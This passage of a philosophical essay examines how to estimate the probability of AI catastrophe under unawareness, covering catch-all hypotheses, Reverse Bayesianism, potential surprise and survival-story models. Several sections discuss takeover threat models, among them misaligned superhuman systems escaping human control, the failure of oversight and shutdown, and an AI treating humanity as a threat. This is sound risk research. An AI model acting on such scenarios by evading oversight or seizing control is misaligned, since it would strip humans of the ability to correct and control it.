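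Expansion can show that a list of positively described alternatives is incomplete, including a list inside one of the halves. The forecaster who divided the whole 0.10 between takeover and misuse may have discarded the assignment in which C is true and both of these are false. Thinking of a laboratory accident restores that assignment. This does expand the set of possibilities the forecaster considers, but C is true in the new one, so it belongs in C and the two-way split still covers everything.

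Steele and Stefánsson's model handles this forecaster rather well. At first they have no credence in the accident, not even the credence of 0 that they were stuck with on the standard theory. When their awareness grows, they move to a new space in which their credence in the accident can be above 0.

Some splits only look like a predicate and its negation. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson describe a tenant who is wondering whether to buy a flat and considers two possibilities, that the current flat will be available at a higher rent or that it will be available at the same or a lower rent. Both possibilities assume that the flat will be available, but the landlord might sell it. Similarly, "people stay in control or AI systems take control" leaves out futures in which nobody is in control, which "AI systems take control or they don't" includes.

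All this assumes that anyone who can think of C can also think of not-C. The philosopher Edward Elliott gives a reason to believe this in *Unawareness and Implicit Belief* (2018). He points out that a map which can show that Sydney is on the coast can also show that it isn't, by placing the city inland, with no need for a "not" symbol. If the mind represents the world in a similar way, anyone who can think of a proposition can also think of its negation.

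Elliott also imagines an agent called Iggy, who can tell whether one proposition is true but lacks a concept needed for a second. Together the two propositions divide the possible worlds into four kinds. Iggy can distinguish the worlds where the first proposition is true from those where it is false, even though he can't see the differences the second makes within either set. A forecaster can likewise distinguish catastrophe from its absence without being able to describe everything that could happen in either case.

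For Elliott, being aware of a proposition means having the concepts needed to think of it. Other writers use "awareness" for what someone is attending to or has taken into account. In that sense, a person could worry about catastrophe without being aware of the possibility that it won't happen.

### The economists' unawareness structures

Economists have a model in which an event and its negation can fail to cover every possibility. In *Interactive Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004) replace the single outcome space with a collection of spaces, some with a richer vocabulary than others. Steele and Stefánsson took from this work the idea that the outcome space depends on what a person is aware of.

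Each state in a richer space has a counterpart in every poorer one, found by erasing the facts that the poorer vocabulary can't express. An event consists of some of the states in one space, called its base space, and every state in a richer space that adds detail to one of them. Its negation is built the same way from the remaining states of the base space. Neither includes states from spaces too poor to express the event.

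In a case with just two spaces, the poorer one can express a single fact, whether AI makes most people richer, so it has two states. The other can also express C, so it has four, which makes six states altogether. C is true in two of the four and false in the other two. The two states in the poorer space belong neither to C nor to not-C, because that space can't express catastrophe. Both spaces can express "AI makes most people richer", so it is true in three of the six states and false in the other three.

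Heifetz and colleagues give a larger example with three facts and a separate space for each subset of them, including the empty one. Each fact is true in nine of the 27 states, false in nine, and impossible to express in the other nine.

The gap in "catastrophe or not" is only in the poorer spaces. *Awareness Logic* (Belardinelli and Rendsvig, 2020), which reconstructs the model in a form more familiar to logicians, notes that an event and its negation don't partition the whole structure, but do partition every space at least as rich as the event's own. In the two-space case, C and not-C have two states each in the richer space, with none left over. A third space that can also express whether a laboratory accident happens has eight states, with C true in four and false in four. New vocabulary divides the two halves more finely without adding any states outside them.

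A forecaster who has a credence in C is already using a space that can express C. Heifetz and colleagues also prove that a person is aware of an event if and only if they are aware of its negation, so anyone aware of C is also aware of not-C. The two leftover states represent the outlook of someone who has never conceived of AI causing a catastrophe.

Being unaware of catastrophe (C) is different from giving it a credence of 0 and its negation a credence of 1. *Preference-Based Unawareness* (Schipper 2013) shows how the difference would appear in a person's choices. An event is null for you if your choices don't depend on what a bet would pay if the event happened. For someone who is sure that AI is safe, C is null but not-C isn't, whereas for someone who is unaware of C, both are null.

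Asking the question can change this. In *Awareness and AGM Belief Revision*, a paper on how beliefs and awareness should change, Schipper (2026) uses the example of an invented disease, cuppacupitis. If someone tells you that you either have cuppacupitis or don't, you learn nothing about your health, but you become aware of a disease. Likewise, "AI will cause a catastrophe or it won't" rules out no future, but it gives someone who had never considered the matter a space that can express C. In that space, C and not-C together cover everything.

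Piermont (2024), in *Algebraic Semantics for Relative Truth, Awareness, and Possibility*, gives an example where the limit comes from the world instead of anyone's ignorance. Plants on a planet with only red light photosynthesise in one of two ways, X or Y. Scientists there conclude that any plant that doesn't use X uses Y. On another planet, which has only blue light, there is a third method, Z, which can't exist under red light. So "not X" means Y on the red planet and "Y or Z" on the blue one.

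But on both planets every plant either uses X or doesn't. The step from "not X" to Y holds only on the red planet. A forecaster makes the same kind of mistake by assuming that without a catastrophe, the future will be the particular good one they had in mind.

Another of Piermont's examples does raise a problem for a two-way split. He treats "there is a quantum algorithm that breaks this protocol" as true or false only where quantum computers exist. Someone who treated "AGI takes over" the same way would have to call it neither true nor false in a future without AGI. A forecaster can avoid this by stating that not-C includes such futures.

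### Would you bet your life on it?

In *On Algebra Relativisation*, de Canson argues that a space should not depend on what a person is aware of. If awareness means what they are actively thinking about, the space changes whenever their attention wanders. Such a space may be useful for describing how people choose, but it is less useful for working out how they should choose.

If awareness means what a reasoner can understand or articulate, the result is worse. Someone who can articulate only thrillers and comedies must give "thriller or comedy" a credence of 1, because it covers every possibility in their space. On the usual theory of choice, they should then accept a bet that pays $1 if the film is a thriller or a comedy and kills them if it is anything else, because they give the second outcome no probability. De Canson calls this "patently absurd", and a person who can't name a third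 genre can still think there may be one.

Steele and Stefánsson could answer that nobody can offer this bet without mentioning the possibility of "anything else". Hearing the terms would make the person suspect they had missed something, much as hearing about cuppacupitis makes you aware of it. That would deal with the offered bet, but people often take risks without anyone spelling out the terms. The tenant who keeps renting, for example, is betting that the flat will stay available. In their book, Steele and Stefánsson say that people arguably should anticipate becoming more aware, but they treat this as an addition to the basic model.

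De Canson suggests basing the space on what the person takes to be possible. Someone who merely can't name a third genre still thinks one is possible, so their space includes a catch-all. Someone convinced that no third genre could exist has no catch-all, and from their own point of view they are right to take the bet. The catch-all doesn't depend on what the person is thinking about at the time. If you momentarily forget that dramas exist, de Canson would still include a catch-all in your space, while Steele and Stefánsson would leave it out.

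This is a better account of what someone ought to consider, but people will still sometimes have to expand their space of possibilities. Someone who thought a third genre impossible has to do so when they see a drama. The same is true of a forecaster who was convinced that every catastrophe must be a takeover or a case of misuse, and then learns of another kind.

The betting objection doesn't work against a true two-way split. On either account, a forecaster who considers only C and not-C gives "C or not-C" a credence of 1 and can safely bet their life on it, provided that C is clear enough to be true or false in every future. The accounts still disagree on whether the credence in not-C is about futures that the forecaster can't conceive of. It is if the space contains every possible world, as de Canson argued in her earlier paper. For Steele and Stefánsson, not-C is the bare possibility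 that C is false, and it contains no more specific possibilities until the forecaster thinks of them.

On de Canson's view, a forecaster dividing up the 0.90 who thinks there could be good futures beyond those they can describe needs a catch-all for the rest. On Steele and Stefánsson's view, they need one only if they suspect they have left something out. Anyone who takes the worry about unimagined outcomes seriously already suspects this, so they need a catch-all on either view.

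## The case that covering a scenario is not the same as weighing it

A forecaster can accept that not-C covers every harmless future and still assign it the wrong probability. Suppose they reach 0.90 by adding up the probabilities of the harmless futures they can think of. Any harmless future they missed still belongs to not-C, but its probability is missing from the 0.90. The philosopher Leonard Dung raised this objection to a method of estimating P(doom) that starts from the ways humanity might survive.

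### Four survival stories

The method comes from Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's *AI Survival Stories* (2025). They start with a two-premise argument for doom: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If AI doesn't destroy humanity, one of the premises must be false, and a survival story is a way for a premise to be false. They look a few thousand years ahead and count humanity as surviving if it avoids extinction, near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy.

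In two of the four stories, the first premise is false. In a technical plateau, the science is too hard for anyone ever to build an AI system powerful enough to threaten humanity. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. In the other two stories, the second premise is false. In alignment, powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity. In oversight, people can reliably detect and disable any system that aims to destroy humanity.

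Cappelen and colleagues see problems with all four. Much talent and money is going into AI, and millions of systems at roughly human level could be dangerous even if nobody builds anything smarter. A lasting ban needs the whole world to agree, but each country gains by continuing development. AI systems and people may compete for resources, which makes alignment harder. Oversight has to work almost perfectly for a very long time, but human overseers and shutdown switches sometimes fail. A risk of 0.1 percent a year compounds to about 63 percent over a thousand years.

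Doom happens only if all four stories fail. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four biased coins, where the first head saves humanity. Let T, B, A and O stand for the success of the technical plateau, the ban, alignment and oversight. Then

P(doom) = P(not-T) × P(not-B | not-T) × P(not-A | not-T, not-B) × P(not-O | not-T, not-B, not-A)

Each factor is the chance that a story fails if the earlier ones have failed, so the formula doesn't require the stories to be independent. They work out P(doom) for five imaginary forecasters, who differ in how likely they think each story is to succeed once the earlier ones have failed:

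| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0001 |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| Alignment fan | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.216 |
| Cultural plateau fan | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4788 |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6561 |

The pessimist's P(doom) is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their failure probabilities for any single story differ only by a factor of nine. Cappelen and colleagues also consider someone who gives each story a 5 to 25 percent chance. They put that person's P(doom) between 24 and 81 percent, but the lower figure should be 32 percent (0.75 to the fourth power).

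They conclude that the strong optimist is unreasonable and that the risk is probably at least 5 percent. Anyone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of at most 80 percent accepts at least a 20 percent chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep P(doom) below 5 percent, that person must be more than 75 percent confident that alignment or oversight would then work. The arithmetic is right, and it gives optimists a specific claim to defend.

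### Futures with many rival AI systems

The calculation assumes that humanity can survive only through one of the four stories. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, describes a future that fits none of them well. Many superhuman AI systems exist and keep getting more powerful, so there is no plateau. Many of them have goals that conflict with human ones, so alignment has failed. Some have escaped human control completely, so people can't disable them. Humanity survives because any system that tried to take over would face others strong enough to stop it. Dung compares this to why no human has caused an existential catastrophe so far. Nobody can do it alone, and a large group who wanted to would find it hard to coordinate.

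Cappelen and colleagues had called such futures a limit case of oversight. They classified some other odd cases the same way, including rescue by God or aliens. But they define oversight as "we" detecting and disabling dangerous systems, and in Dung's scenario people do neither. Their arguments against oversight also don't clearly apply. If no single system can cause doom, humanity may be about as safe as on a plateau.

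Dung argues that a scenario affects the estimate only if somebody has considered it. On this view, it doesn't help to add a fifth story, "any other survival", which makes the list exhaustive by definition, or to stretch "oversight" to include rival AI systems.

Suppose each of the four stories fails with probability 0.5, so that P(doom) is 0.0625. The forecaster then thinks of rival AI systems and decides that, if everything else has failed, rivalry will also fail with probability 0.8. P(doom) falls to 0.0625 × 0.8, or 0.05. If the forecaster counts rivalry as a kind of oversight instead, the chance that oversight fails falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and P(doom) is again 0.05. The result depends on whether the forecaster considered the scenario when choosing the numbers, not on where it goes in the list. "Doom or not doom" covered rivalry from the start, but the forecaster still had the wrong probability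 for each half.

The same oversight costs the pessimist more. A fifth story that fails with probability 0.8 takes 0.66 down to 0.52.

Dung also makes the usual objection that nobody can estimate the probability of a catch-all without some concrete idea of what it contains. De Canson's example of the physicist shows that this goes too far. Leaving out the fifth story amounts to being certain that it will fail. Someone who suspects that humanity might survive in an unforeseen way does better to put the probability of failure at 0.9 than at 1, even if they couldn't defend 0.9 against 0.8. But Dung is right that naming a catch-all doesn't help you decide what probability to give it.

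People may also be bad at judging catch-alls. Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, discusses a bias in which people give a broad category less probability than they would give its parts in total. For example, someone might think a delay tomorrow fairly unlikely, but then give oversleeping, traffic and a chance meeting probabilities that add up to more than they gave the delay. If so, forecasters will tend to give "any other survival" too little probability. But they may also give doom too little, because the survival-story method spells out four ways of surviving and no ways of being destroyed, so the bias could offset the error that worries Dung.

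### Upper and lower bounds

Dung's remedy is to estimate the risk of doom from both survival stories and destruction stories. People will probably miss some stories of either kind. Those who list survival stories will therefore tend to overestimate the risk, so Dung treats their answer as an upper bound. Those who take the more traditional approach of listing destruction stories, such as takeover by misaligned AI or deliberate misuse, will tend to underestimate it, so their answer is a lower bound. This gives a range without requiring a complete list of scenarios, and the range should narrow as people examine more of them.

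Dung adds that a conflict between the bounds shows that at least one of them is wrong. The forecaster who gives takeover 0.06 and misuse 0.04 has a lower bound of 0.10. If they also give even odds to each of the four survival stories, their upper bound is 0.0625, which is below the lower bound. This check is useful because someone could easily hold both sets of opinions without noticing the conflict.

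Suppose the forecaster becomes less confident in the survival stories and the upper bound rises to 0.30. They now give 0.70 to the survival stories they have listed and 0.10 to the listed catastrophes. The remaining 0.20 belongs to futures on neither list. Each of those futures is in C or in not-C, but the forecaster has no estimate of how the 0.20 divides between the two.

However, these are true bounds only if the probabilities of the listed stories are right. Overlooking a story shifts each estimate in a known direction, but misjudging a story's probability can shift it either way. Suppose a better-informed person would say that each of the four survival stories fails with probability 0.6, and that rivalry fails with probability 0.8. That person's P(doom) is 0.6<sup>4</sup> × 0.8, or about 0.10. A forecaster who used 0.5 for each of the four stories and overlooked rivalry would get an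 "upper bound" of 0.0625, which is much too low. The lower bound can be wrong too. If misuse deserved 0.01 instead of 0.04, and the forecaster also missed a laboratory accident that deserved 0.02, the total should have been 0.09, which is less than the supposed lower bound of 0.10.

Misjudgement is a real worry because people who accept the list disagree about the probabilities. Rory Svarc defends alignment by pointing out that states often have conflicting goals without destroying each other. In a December 2025 reply to their critics, Cappelen and colleagues answer that states deter one another because they are comparably powerful, whereas humanity may not be able to deter a superintelligent AI. Neither argument settles what probability alignment should get.

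Kate Vredenburgh, another critic, raises a different problem for the upper bound. AI might slowly weaken many connected institutions until a shock makes them fail together, which she compares to banks cutting their cash reserves for years before a financial crisis. No single AI system would have to be very powerful, so a technical plateau might not save humanity. If a plateau has a probability of 0.5 and one plateau in ten ends this way, the moderate optimist's P(doom) rises by 0.05, from 0.0625 to 0.1125.

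Cappelen and colleagues reply that if relatively weak AI systems could cause extinction over hundreds of years, the situation is not a technical plateau as they define it. So it remains true by definition that a technical plateau saves humanity from AI. But anyone who gave the plateau a probability of 0.5 without considering such a slow collapse should now give it a lower one. Dung's own objection has the same form, except that the overlooked possibility is a way of surviving.

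In response to Dung, Cappelen and colleagues are happy to add rival AI systems as a fifth story, and they agree that "in principle" their model gives an upper bound. In their version of the story, though, aligned AI systems restrain misaligned ones, whereas Dung allows for a world in which every system is misaligned and only rivalry keeps them in check. In a simple model, Cappelen and colleagues suppose that the systems bargain over resources and that the aligned ones get a share in proportion to their numbers. Humanity then keeps something, while with a single system everything depends on whether that system is aligned. But the systems might fight instead of bargaining, the misaligned ones might be able to destroy humanity anyway, or the aligned ones might be weaker. Cappelen and colleagues therefore find it hard to say whether one superintelligent system or many would be safer.

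Cappelen and colleagues doubt that overlooked stories make much difference in practice. They compare the problem to predicting whether a friend will come to your party. You could list the obvious reasons your friend might not come, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter, and still miss one, but it would be odd if your friend stayed away for something that wasn't on the list. This comparison is too generous, because people have seen friends miss parties many times and nobody has seen a civilisation survive superhuman AI. They also say that the method is fairly reliable "assuming you've correctly estimated each individual risk", which is a large assumption in this case.

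### Dividing credence equally

Someone who has no idea how likely each story is might decide to treat them all alike. But there is more than one way to do this, and the answers are far apart:

| What the forecaster treats alike | P(doom) with four survival stories | P(doom) with five |
|---|---|---|
| Doom and survival | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Doom and each survival story | 1/5 | 1/6 |
| Success and failure at each layer | 1/16 | 1/32 |

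The last row gives the outcomes unequal weights. With four layers, the technical plateau gets 1/2, the ban 1/4, alignment 1/8, and oversight and doom 1/16 each.

The forecaster knows equally little about AI in every case. In the top row, P(doom) stays at 1/2 only because that forecaster ignores the stories, even when someone thinks of a fifth.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, tries to show that an indifferent forecaster should put P(doom) above 6.25 percent. If AI becomes very powerful, the best way to oversee it will probably be with other AI, which must be aligned. Grossi therefore divides oversight into methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't, and splits oversight's 0.5 chance of success equally between them. If alignment fails, the first kind is impossible, so oversight has only a 0.25 chance of success and P(doom) is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 9.4 percent. A ban on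 research could also count as a crude form of oversight. If oversight is divided equally into methods that need alignment, methods that need a ban and methods that need neither, its chance of success after alignment and the ban have failed is 0.5/3, and P(doom) rises to 10.4 percent.

Grossi's argument doesn't establish that the risk is higher. In the model of Cappelen and colleagues, 0.5 is the chance that oversight works after the ban and alignment have failed, so it already excludes oversight methods that depend on them. Grossi applies indifference to oversight in general and then removes those methods. Someone who is indifferent could use either procedure, so the argument shows only that the result depends on whether one applies indifference before or after removing the methods. Grossi acknowledges that the principle of indifference is controversial.

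Grossi's argument about the catch-all is better. If "other survival stories" gets an even chance, P(doom) halves from 6.25 to 3.125 percent. But if the catch-all contains four stories, and each gets even odds once the previous ones have failed, P(doom) is 0.5<sup>8</sup>, or 0.39 percent. Alexander objected to the same trick in his example of the alien starship. The problem is hard to avoid because people seldom foresee what a technology will become. Engineers developed the steam engine mainly to pump water out of mines, and Bell Laboratories at first saw no use for the laser in telephones.

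Grossi infers that we probably can't give P(doom) a number or even a range, only a value that depends on what we assume about the catch-all. The claim about the range doesn't follow. Doom requires all four listed stories to fail, so if the probabilities given for those failures are right, P(doom) can't exceed their product, and the catch-all can only lower it.

Grossi also considers what happens when people try one of the stories and fail. Suppose an AI accident leads governments to attempt a ban, and research funding dries up. A powerful AI arrives anyway, more slowly and mostly by improving itself. By then, oversight methods are out of date, and the AI may regard humanity as a threat because humanity tried to prevent its existence. Grossi says the model doesn't really represent this. The formula can include it, since the later factors are already conditional on the ban having failed. But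 a ban can fail because nobody tried it or because people tried it and it collapsed. If oversight fails with probability 0.5 in the first case and 0.7 in the second, and the two are equally likely, the right figure is 0.6 and P(doom) is 7.5 percent. A forecaster who thought only of the first case would say 6.25 percent, even though "the ban fails" covers both.

### The fastest-moving science of 2023

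Richard Ngo (2023), in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, imagines asking someone 200 years ago whether physics would be the fastest-moving science in 2023. They would give a credence to each science they knew and each future one they could imagine, but they would very likely fail to think of computer science, which Ngo takes to be the fastest-moving.

"Physics or not physics" covers computer science, but the person had no reason connected with computers to put any credence on "not physics". They could still put some there because new sciences keep appearing. This uncertainty comes from thinking about one's own ignorance instead of from a model of the world, so Ngo calls it Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight. Ngo thinks people can estimate it from the kind of evidence behind their model, such as how long they have studied the subject and how many correct predictions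 they have made.

Unknown possibilities can change which answer is most likely, although a commenter argued that they can't because they apply equally to every hypothesis. In the physics example, suppose the person gives physics 0.6 and the other known sciences 0.4. If they then set aside 0.3 for sciences nobody has thought of and scale the rest down in proportion, physics falls to 0.42 and "no" becomes the more likely answer.

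This works because every unimagined science counts towards "no", whereas unimagined AI futures fall on both sides of the split.

Ngo suggests that such a belief is probably best reported as some percentage true, some percentage false, and the rest Knightian uncertainty. The forecaster with bounds of 0.10 and 0.30 could say 10 percent doom, 70 percent survival and 20 percent unknown. In practice, Ngo says, people tend to add the unknown part to whichever side they think does not have the burden of proof. Ngo calls this unprincipled, and it can make a large difference. In this example, P(doom) is 10 percent if the burden falls on those who predict doom and 30 percent if it falls on those who predict survival. Cappelen and colleagues in effect count every unlisted future as doom, and they say that one advantage of their approach is that it puts the burden of proof on the sceptics.

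### Shackle's potential surprise

Probabilities must add up to 1, so a forecaster who takes credence away from C must give it to not-C. The economist G. L. S. Shackle proposed a measure without this rule. It records how surprised you would be if something happened, rather than how strongly you believe it will. Zero means that you see nothing that would prevent it, and the top of the scale, say 10, means that you think it impossible.

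Derbyshire recommends Shackle's theory of potential surprise to risk analysts because it avoids a problem with catch-all categories. In 1981 the risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick imagined a critic who would never trust a list of scenarios, because of the ones its makers hadn't thought of. They suggested adding a catch-all for those scenarios. Shackle also used a catch-all, but called it an "insidious fallacy" to think that this alone solves the problem, because the catch-all still needs a probability. Potential surprise avoids this difficulty because finding one outcome unsurprising doesn't make the others more surprising.

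In Shackle's system, a hypothesis and its negation form an exhaustive set. At least one member of any exhaustive set must have zero surprise, and all of them may. So a forecaster can assign zero surprise to both C and not-C, which means that neither would surprise them and they believe neither. This differs from giving each a probability of 0.5, because someone who does that should think C is as likely as heads on a fair coin, while someone with zero surprise at both has made no such comparison.

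Not-C is only as surprising as the least surprising way it could come about. Suppose a forecaster gives the technical plateau a surprise of 6, the ban 7, alignment 3 and oversight 4. Then survival gets 3, and doom must get 0, so the forecaster leans towards doom. Adding rival AI systems at 5 changes nothing, because alignment is still the least surprising way to survive. But if the forecaster adds "any other survival" at 0, survival also falls to 0 and the forecaster no longer leans towards doom.

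Derbyshire is therefore right that a new scenario need not change the surprise attached to the old ones, but it can still change the surprise attached to not-C as a whole. Shackle's measure reduces Dung's problem without removing it. An overlooked survival story matters only if it is less surprising than every survival story already listed, whereas with probabilities any overlooked story in which humanity might survive lowers P(doom).

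In *Knightian Uncertainty Meets Ranking Theory*, Spohn reviews several other non-probabilistic measures, starting with Shackle's. He favours ranking theory, partly because it fully explains how degrees of belief should change.

Shackle's approach loses information. Two forecasters might both give C and not-C zero surprise, although one would put the probability of catastrophe at 2 percent and the other at 60 percent if pressed. Shackle has people choose between options by comparing the most striking gain and the most striking loss that each could bring, allowing for how surprising they would be. In Derbyshire's example, an entrepreneur considering a $5,000 investment concentrates on a loss of $10,000, with a surprise of about 3, and a gain of $25,000, with a surprise of about 4. If two AI policies had the same best and worst outcomes, and none of these would be surprising, someone using Shackle's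 method would rate the policies equally even if catastrophe were thirty times as likely under one of them.

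## When a newly imagined scenario should change the probability of catastrophe

Suppose the forecaster who gives catastrophe (C) a credence of 0.10 thinks for the first time of a deadly pathogen escaping from an automated laboratory. People who agree that this outcome belongs in C can still disagree about whether the forecaster should raise the 0.10.

### Keeping the ratios the same

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases in 2013 and called it Reverse Bayesianism. When someone becomes aware of a new possibility, the ratios between their old credences should stay the same. If P stands for their credences before the awareness growth and P<sup>+</sup> for their credences afterwards, then for any A and B they had already thought of,

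P(A) / P(B) = P<sup>+</sup>(A) / P<sup>+</sup>(B)

Richard Bradley accepts a very general version of the rule. *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) explains it with Bradley's own example of someone wondering about tomorrow's weather. They have considered whether it will be cloudy, rainy, snowy or sunny, and whether it will be cold or hot. If they realise that it could also be humid or not humid, every possibility splits in two. Bradley holds that a credence of 0.2 in "cold and cloudy" should stay at 0.2, because discovering that their categories were too coarse gives them no reason to change their opinion about those categories. If they realise instead that it might be misty, which they take to exclude the other four kinds of weather, their old credences have to fall to make room for it. But if they thought cold rain was four times as likely as cold snow before,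 they should still think so.

For a two-way split, this means that thinking of a new scenario should never change the credence in C. Every new scenario falls in either C or not-C, so thinking of one only divides one of those two cells. The formula gives the same result. The credences in C and not-C stay in the ratio 1 to 9 and must sum to 1, so they remain 0.10 and 0.90 until evidence arrives.

Steele and Stefánsson avoid this consequence by stating the rule only for pairs of incompatible basic propositions. They point out that if it also covered a proposition and its negation, old credences could never change, which would leave no room for expansion. Not-C isn't a basic proposition, because it contains "not". If the forecaster's basic propositions are C, takeover and misuse, the only incompatible pair is takeover and misuse. The restricted rule then requires takeover to remain one and a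 half times as likely as misuse, but it doesn't limit how much the probability of C can change, whereas the unrestricted version of Reverse Bayesianism fixes that probability completely.

### The Other Tenant and The Other Tails

Mahtani argues that no version of the rule can be right, because two cases with the same structure call for different responses.

In The Other Tenant, you are staying with Bob, who rents a room in a flat where his landlord also lives. You hear someone singing in the shower. You think it must be either the landlord or Bob, and give each a credence of 0.5. Since Bob is a tenant, your credence that a tenant is singing is also 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant.

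Reverse Bayesianism gives an absurd result here. "A tenant is singing" and "Bob is singing" had equal credences before the other tenant was considered, and the rule requires them to stay equal, so the proposition that the other tenant is singing gets a credence of 0. Limiting the rule to incompatible propositions doesn't help. "The landlord is singing" and "a tenant is singing" must stay equal, so each keeps 0.5. "The landlord is singing" and "Bob is singing" must also stay equal, so Bob keeps 0.5 as well and the other tenant still gets 0.

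Steele and Stefánsson had suggested that the ratio between the probabilities of two propositions should stay the same only if the new possibility is evidentially irrelevant to the comparison. It is irrelevant if it rules out both propositions, or if supposing it true would leave the ratio unchanged. If the other tenant is singing, then neither the landlord nor Bob is, so those two should stay equally probable. But "a tenant is singing" would be true and "the landlord is singing" false, so the ratio between these two can change. If you give the other tenant 0.2, the landlord and Bob get 0.4 each, and your credence that a tenant is singing rises to 0.6, which seems right.

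In The Other Tails, somebody is about to toss a fair ten pence coin. You give heads and tails 0.5 each. You also think the tails side always shows a lion, so your credence that the coin will land lion up is 0.5. Then you become aware that some ten pence coins have Stonehenge on the tails side instead.

The amended rule treats this like the flat. It requires heads and the lion to stay equally probable, so if Stonehenge gets 0.2, heads falls to 0.4 and tails rises to 0.6. This is wrong, because a fair coin doesn't become more likely to land tails when you learn that tails has two designs. Heads and tails should stay at 0.5, and the credence for Stonehenge should come from the lion.

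| | The Other Tenant | The Other Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility that stays whole | The landlord is singing | Heads |
| Possibility that splits | A tenant is singing | Tails |
| The version you knew about | Bob | The lion |
| The new version | Another tenant | Stonehenge |
| Should the possibility that splits become more likely? | Yes | No |

The credences in the two cases match line by line, so no rule that uses only the credences can give the right answer in both. The same problem applies to C, which should rise if the laboratory accident resembles the other tenant but not if it resembles the Stonehenge design. We can't determine which one it resembles from the numbers 0.06, 0.04 and 0.90.

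### Attitudes to things you haven't considered

Mahtani explains this by proposing that people have attitudes towards possibilities they have never considered. Suppose you learn outright that another tenant is singing. If this is your first visit and the place looks like communal accommodation, you will be only mildly surprised. If you have often stayed there, and it is a cosy flat shared by two close friends who tell you everything, you will be astonished. You had not thought of another tenant in either case, so something else must explain the difference. Mahtani thinks it is a disposition you already had, which might be a credence or some other attitude.

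If the probability of catastrophe was a credence, conditionalising on whatever brought the new scenario to mind can sometimes determine how it should change. For example, an unfamiliar tone in the singing you hear might make you think of another tenant and also make it more likely that a tenant is singing. Seeing a coin with a Stonehenge design, however, would make you think of the design without making tails any more likely.

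This works less well when an idea just occurs to you. Mahtani says that the idea needn't change your credences, since ideas come and go all the time. When it does change them, she sees a general problem for Bayesians, who also struggle to explain why a philosopher's credences shift on noticing a connection between three familiar propositions. She also leaves aside radically new concepts. A forecaster probably has some disposition towards laboratory accidents, since pathogens and laboratories are familiar, and can discover it by asking how surprising such a catastrophe would be. People are unlikely to have a disposition towards a catastrophe that takes a century of new science to describe.

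Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, tries to rescue Reverse Bayesianism by separating two steps. A person first works out how their old propositions match their new ones, and only then assigns credences. The forecaster would have to decide whether the old 0.10 belongs to "catastrophe" or to "takeover or misuse", which were equivalent until the forecaster thought of the new scenario. After that, Roussos's version of the rule can handle cases like Mahtani's. But Roussos leaves the matching to the person, advising them to disturb their earlier reasoning as little as possible, so most of the difficulty is now in the first step.

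### What you would have said at the start

In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew takes six arguments for conditionalisation and asks what each implies when someone gains a new possibility instead of new evidence. According to one argument, you should adopt the credences with the highest expected accuracy, calculated using your old credences. If you have learned nothing, your old credences have the highest expected accuracy, so you should keep them. When a new possibility merely splits an old one, this implies that C should stay at 0.10.

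However, the argument works only if you still trust your old credences, and Pettigrew thinks awareness growth often destroys that trust. Roughly, this happens when you realise you would have set your credences differently at the start if you had known about the new possibility. In the flat, you divided your credence equally among the people you knew of. If you had known of two tenants, you would have given each person a third, and so given "a tenant is singing" two thirds. Your credences about how many white rhinos are left in the wild would have been the same, so you can keep those.

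Pettigrew doesn't discuss the coin, but this test gives the right answer for it too. You would have given tails a probability of 0.5 even if you had known about the Stonehenge design from the beginning, because you were relying on the coin's fairness and not on a list of designs.

The test works less well where a person has no evidence. In another of Pettigrew's examples, you know nothing about your friend Jan's politics, so you give a credence of one third to each of liberal, centrist and conservative. Then you learn that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. Pettigrew thinks you could reasonably give each of the four positions a quarter, which raises your credence in "liberal" from a third to a half. The usual drawback of dividing credence equally applies here, since a forecaster could raise the probability of catastrophe just by splitting takeover into "one system"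 and "many systems".

Pettigrew considers the reply that ordoliberalism is only a subcategory, so it shouldn't count equally with conservatism. He answers that the standard categories are a poor guide to how common each view is, partly because getting a position recognised as a separate category can be politically useful. He is right, but that is an equally good reason not to raise your credence in liberalism whenever someone names a new kind of liberalism.

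He also argues that people are sometimes required to change their credences. If you give a third each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative, you will pay £1 for each of three bets that return £3. You break even if Jan is any of these, and lose £3 if Jan is a leftist. Similarly, a forecaster with credences of 0.06 in takeover, 0.04 in misuse and 0.90 in not-C would pay 6p, 4p and 90p for tickets worth £1 each, and lose the whole £1 if there is a laboratory accident. Once they think of the accident, they have to change their credences, but the argument doesn't settle how. They could take credence from takeover and misuse, or from not-C. Someone who bets only on C and not-C, paying 10p and 90p, always holds one winning ticket and has nothing to correct.

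According to Pettigrew, no rule of rationality determines when credences must lose their authority. Two forecasters could start with the same credences, think of the same accident and respond differently without either being irrational. His view is therefore a weak guide to what C should be. It is still useful to ask forecasters whether they would have given the same number had they thought of the accident earlier, because they can usually answer.

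People can also lose confidence in their credences without having thought of anything new. *Awareness and equilibrium* (Hill 2012) describes a doctor who was once the regional specialist in an illness but hasn't read about it for two years. When a patient arrives with the illness, the doctor remembers believing that a certain drug worked well, but no longer believes it firmly enough to prescribe it. Someone who worked out a careful P(doom) two years ago and hasn't followed AI since should probably be just as hesitant to rely on it.

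### The cinema owner

In the cases so far, the new possibility divided one cell and left the other whole. Steele and Stefánsson give an example in which it divides every cell in the same way, but the ratios between the old probabilities still change. At the cinema again, you realise that the dialogue might be easy or hard to follow. It occurs to you that the owner is rather simple-minded, so you expect the dialogue will probably be easy. You associate easy dialogue with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely.

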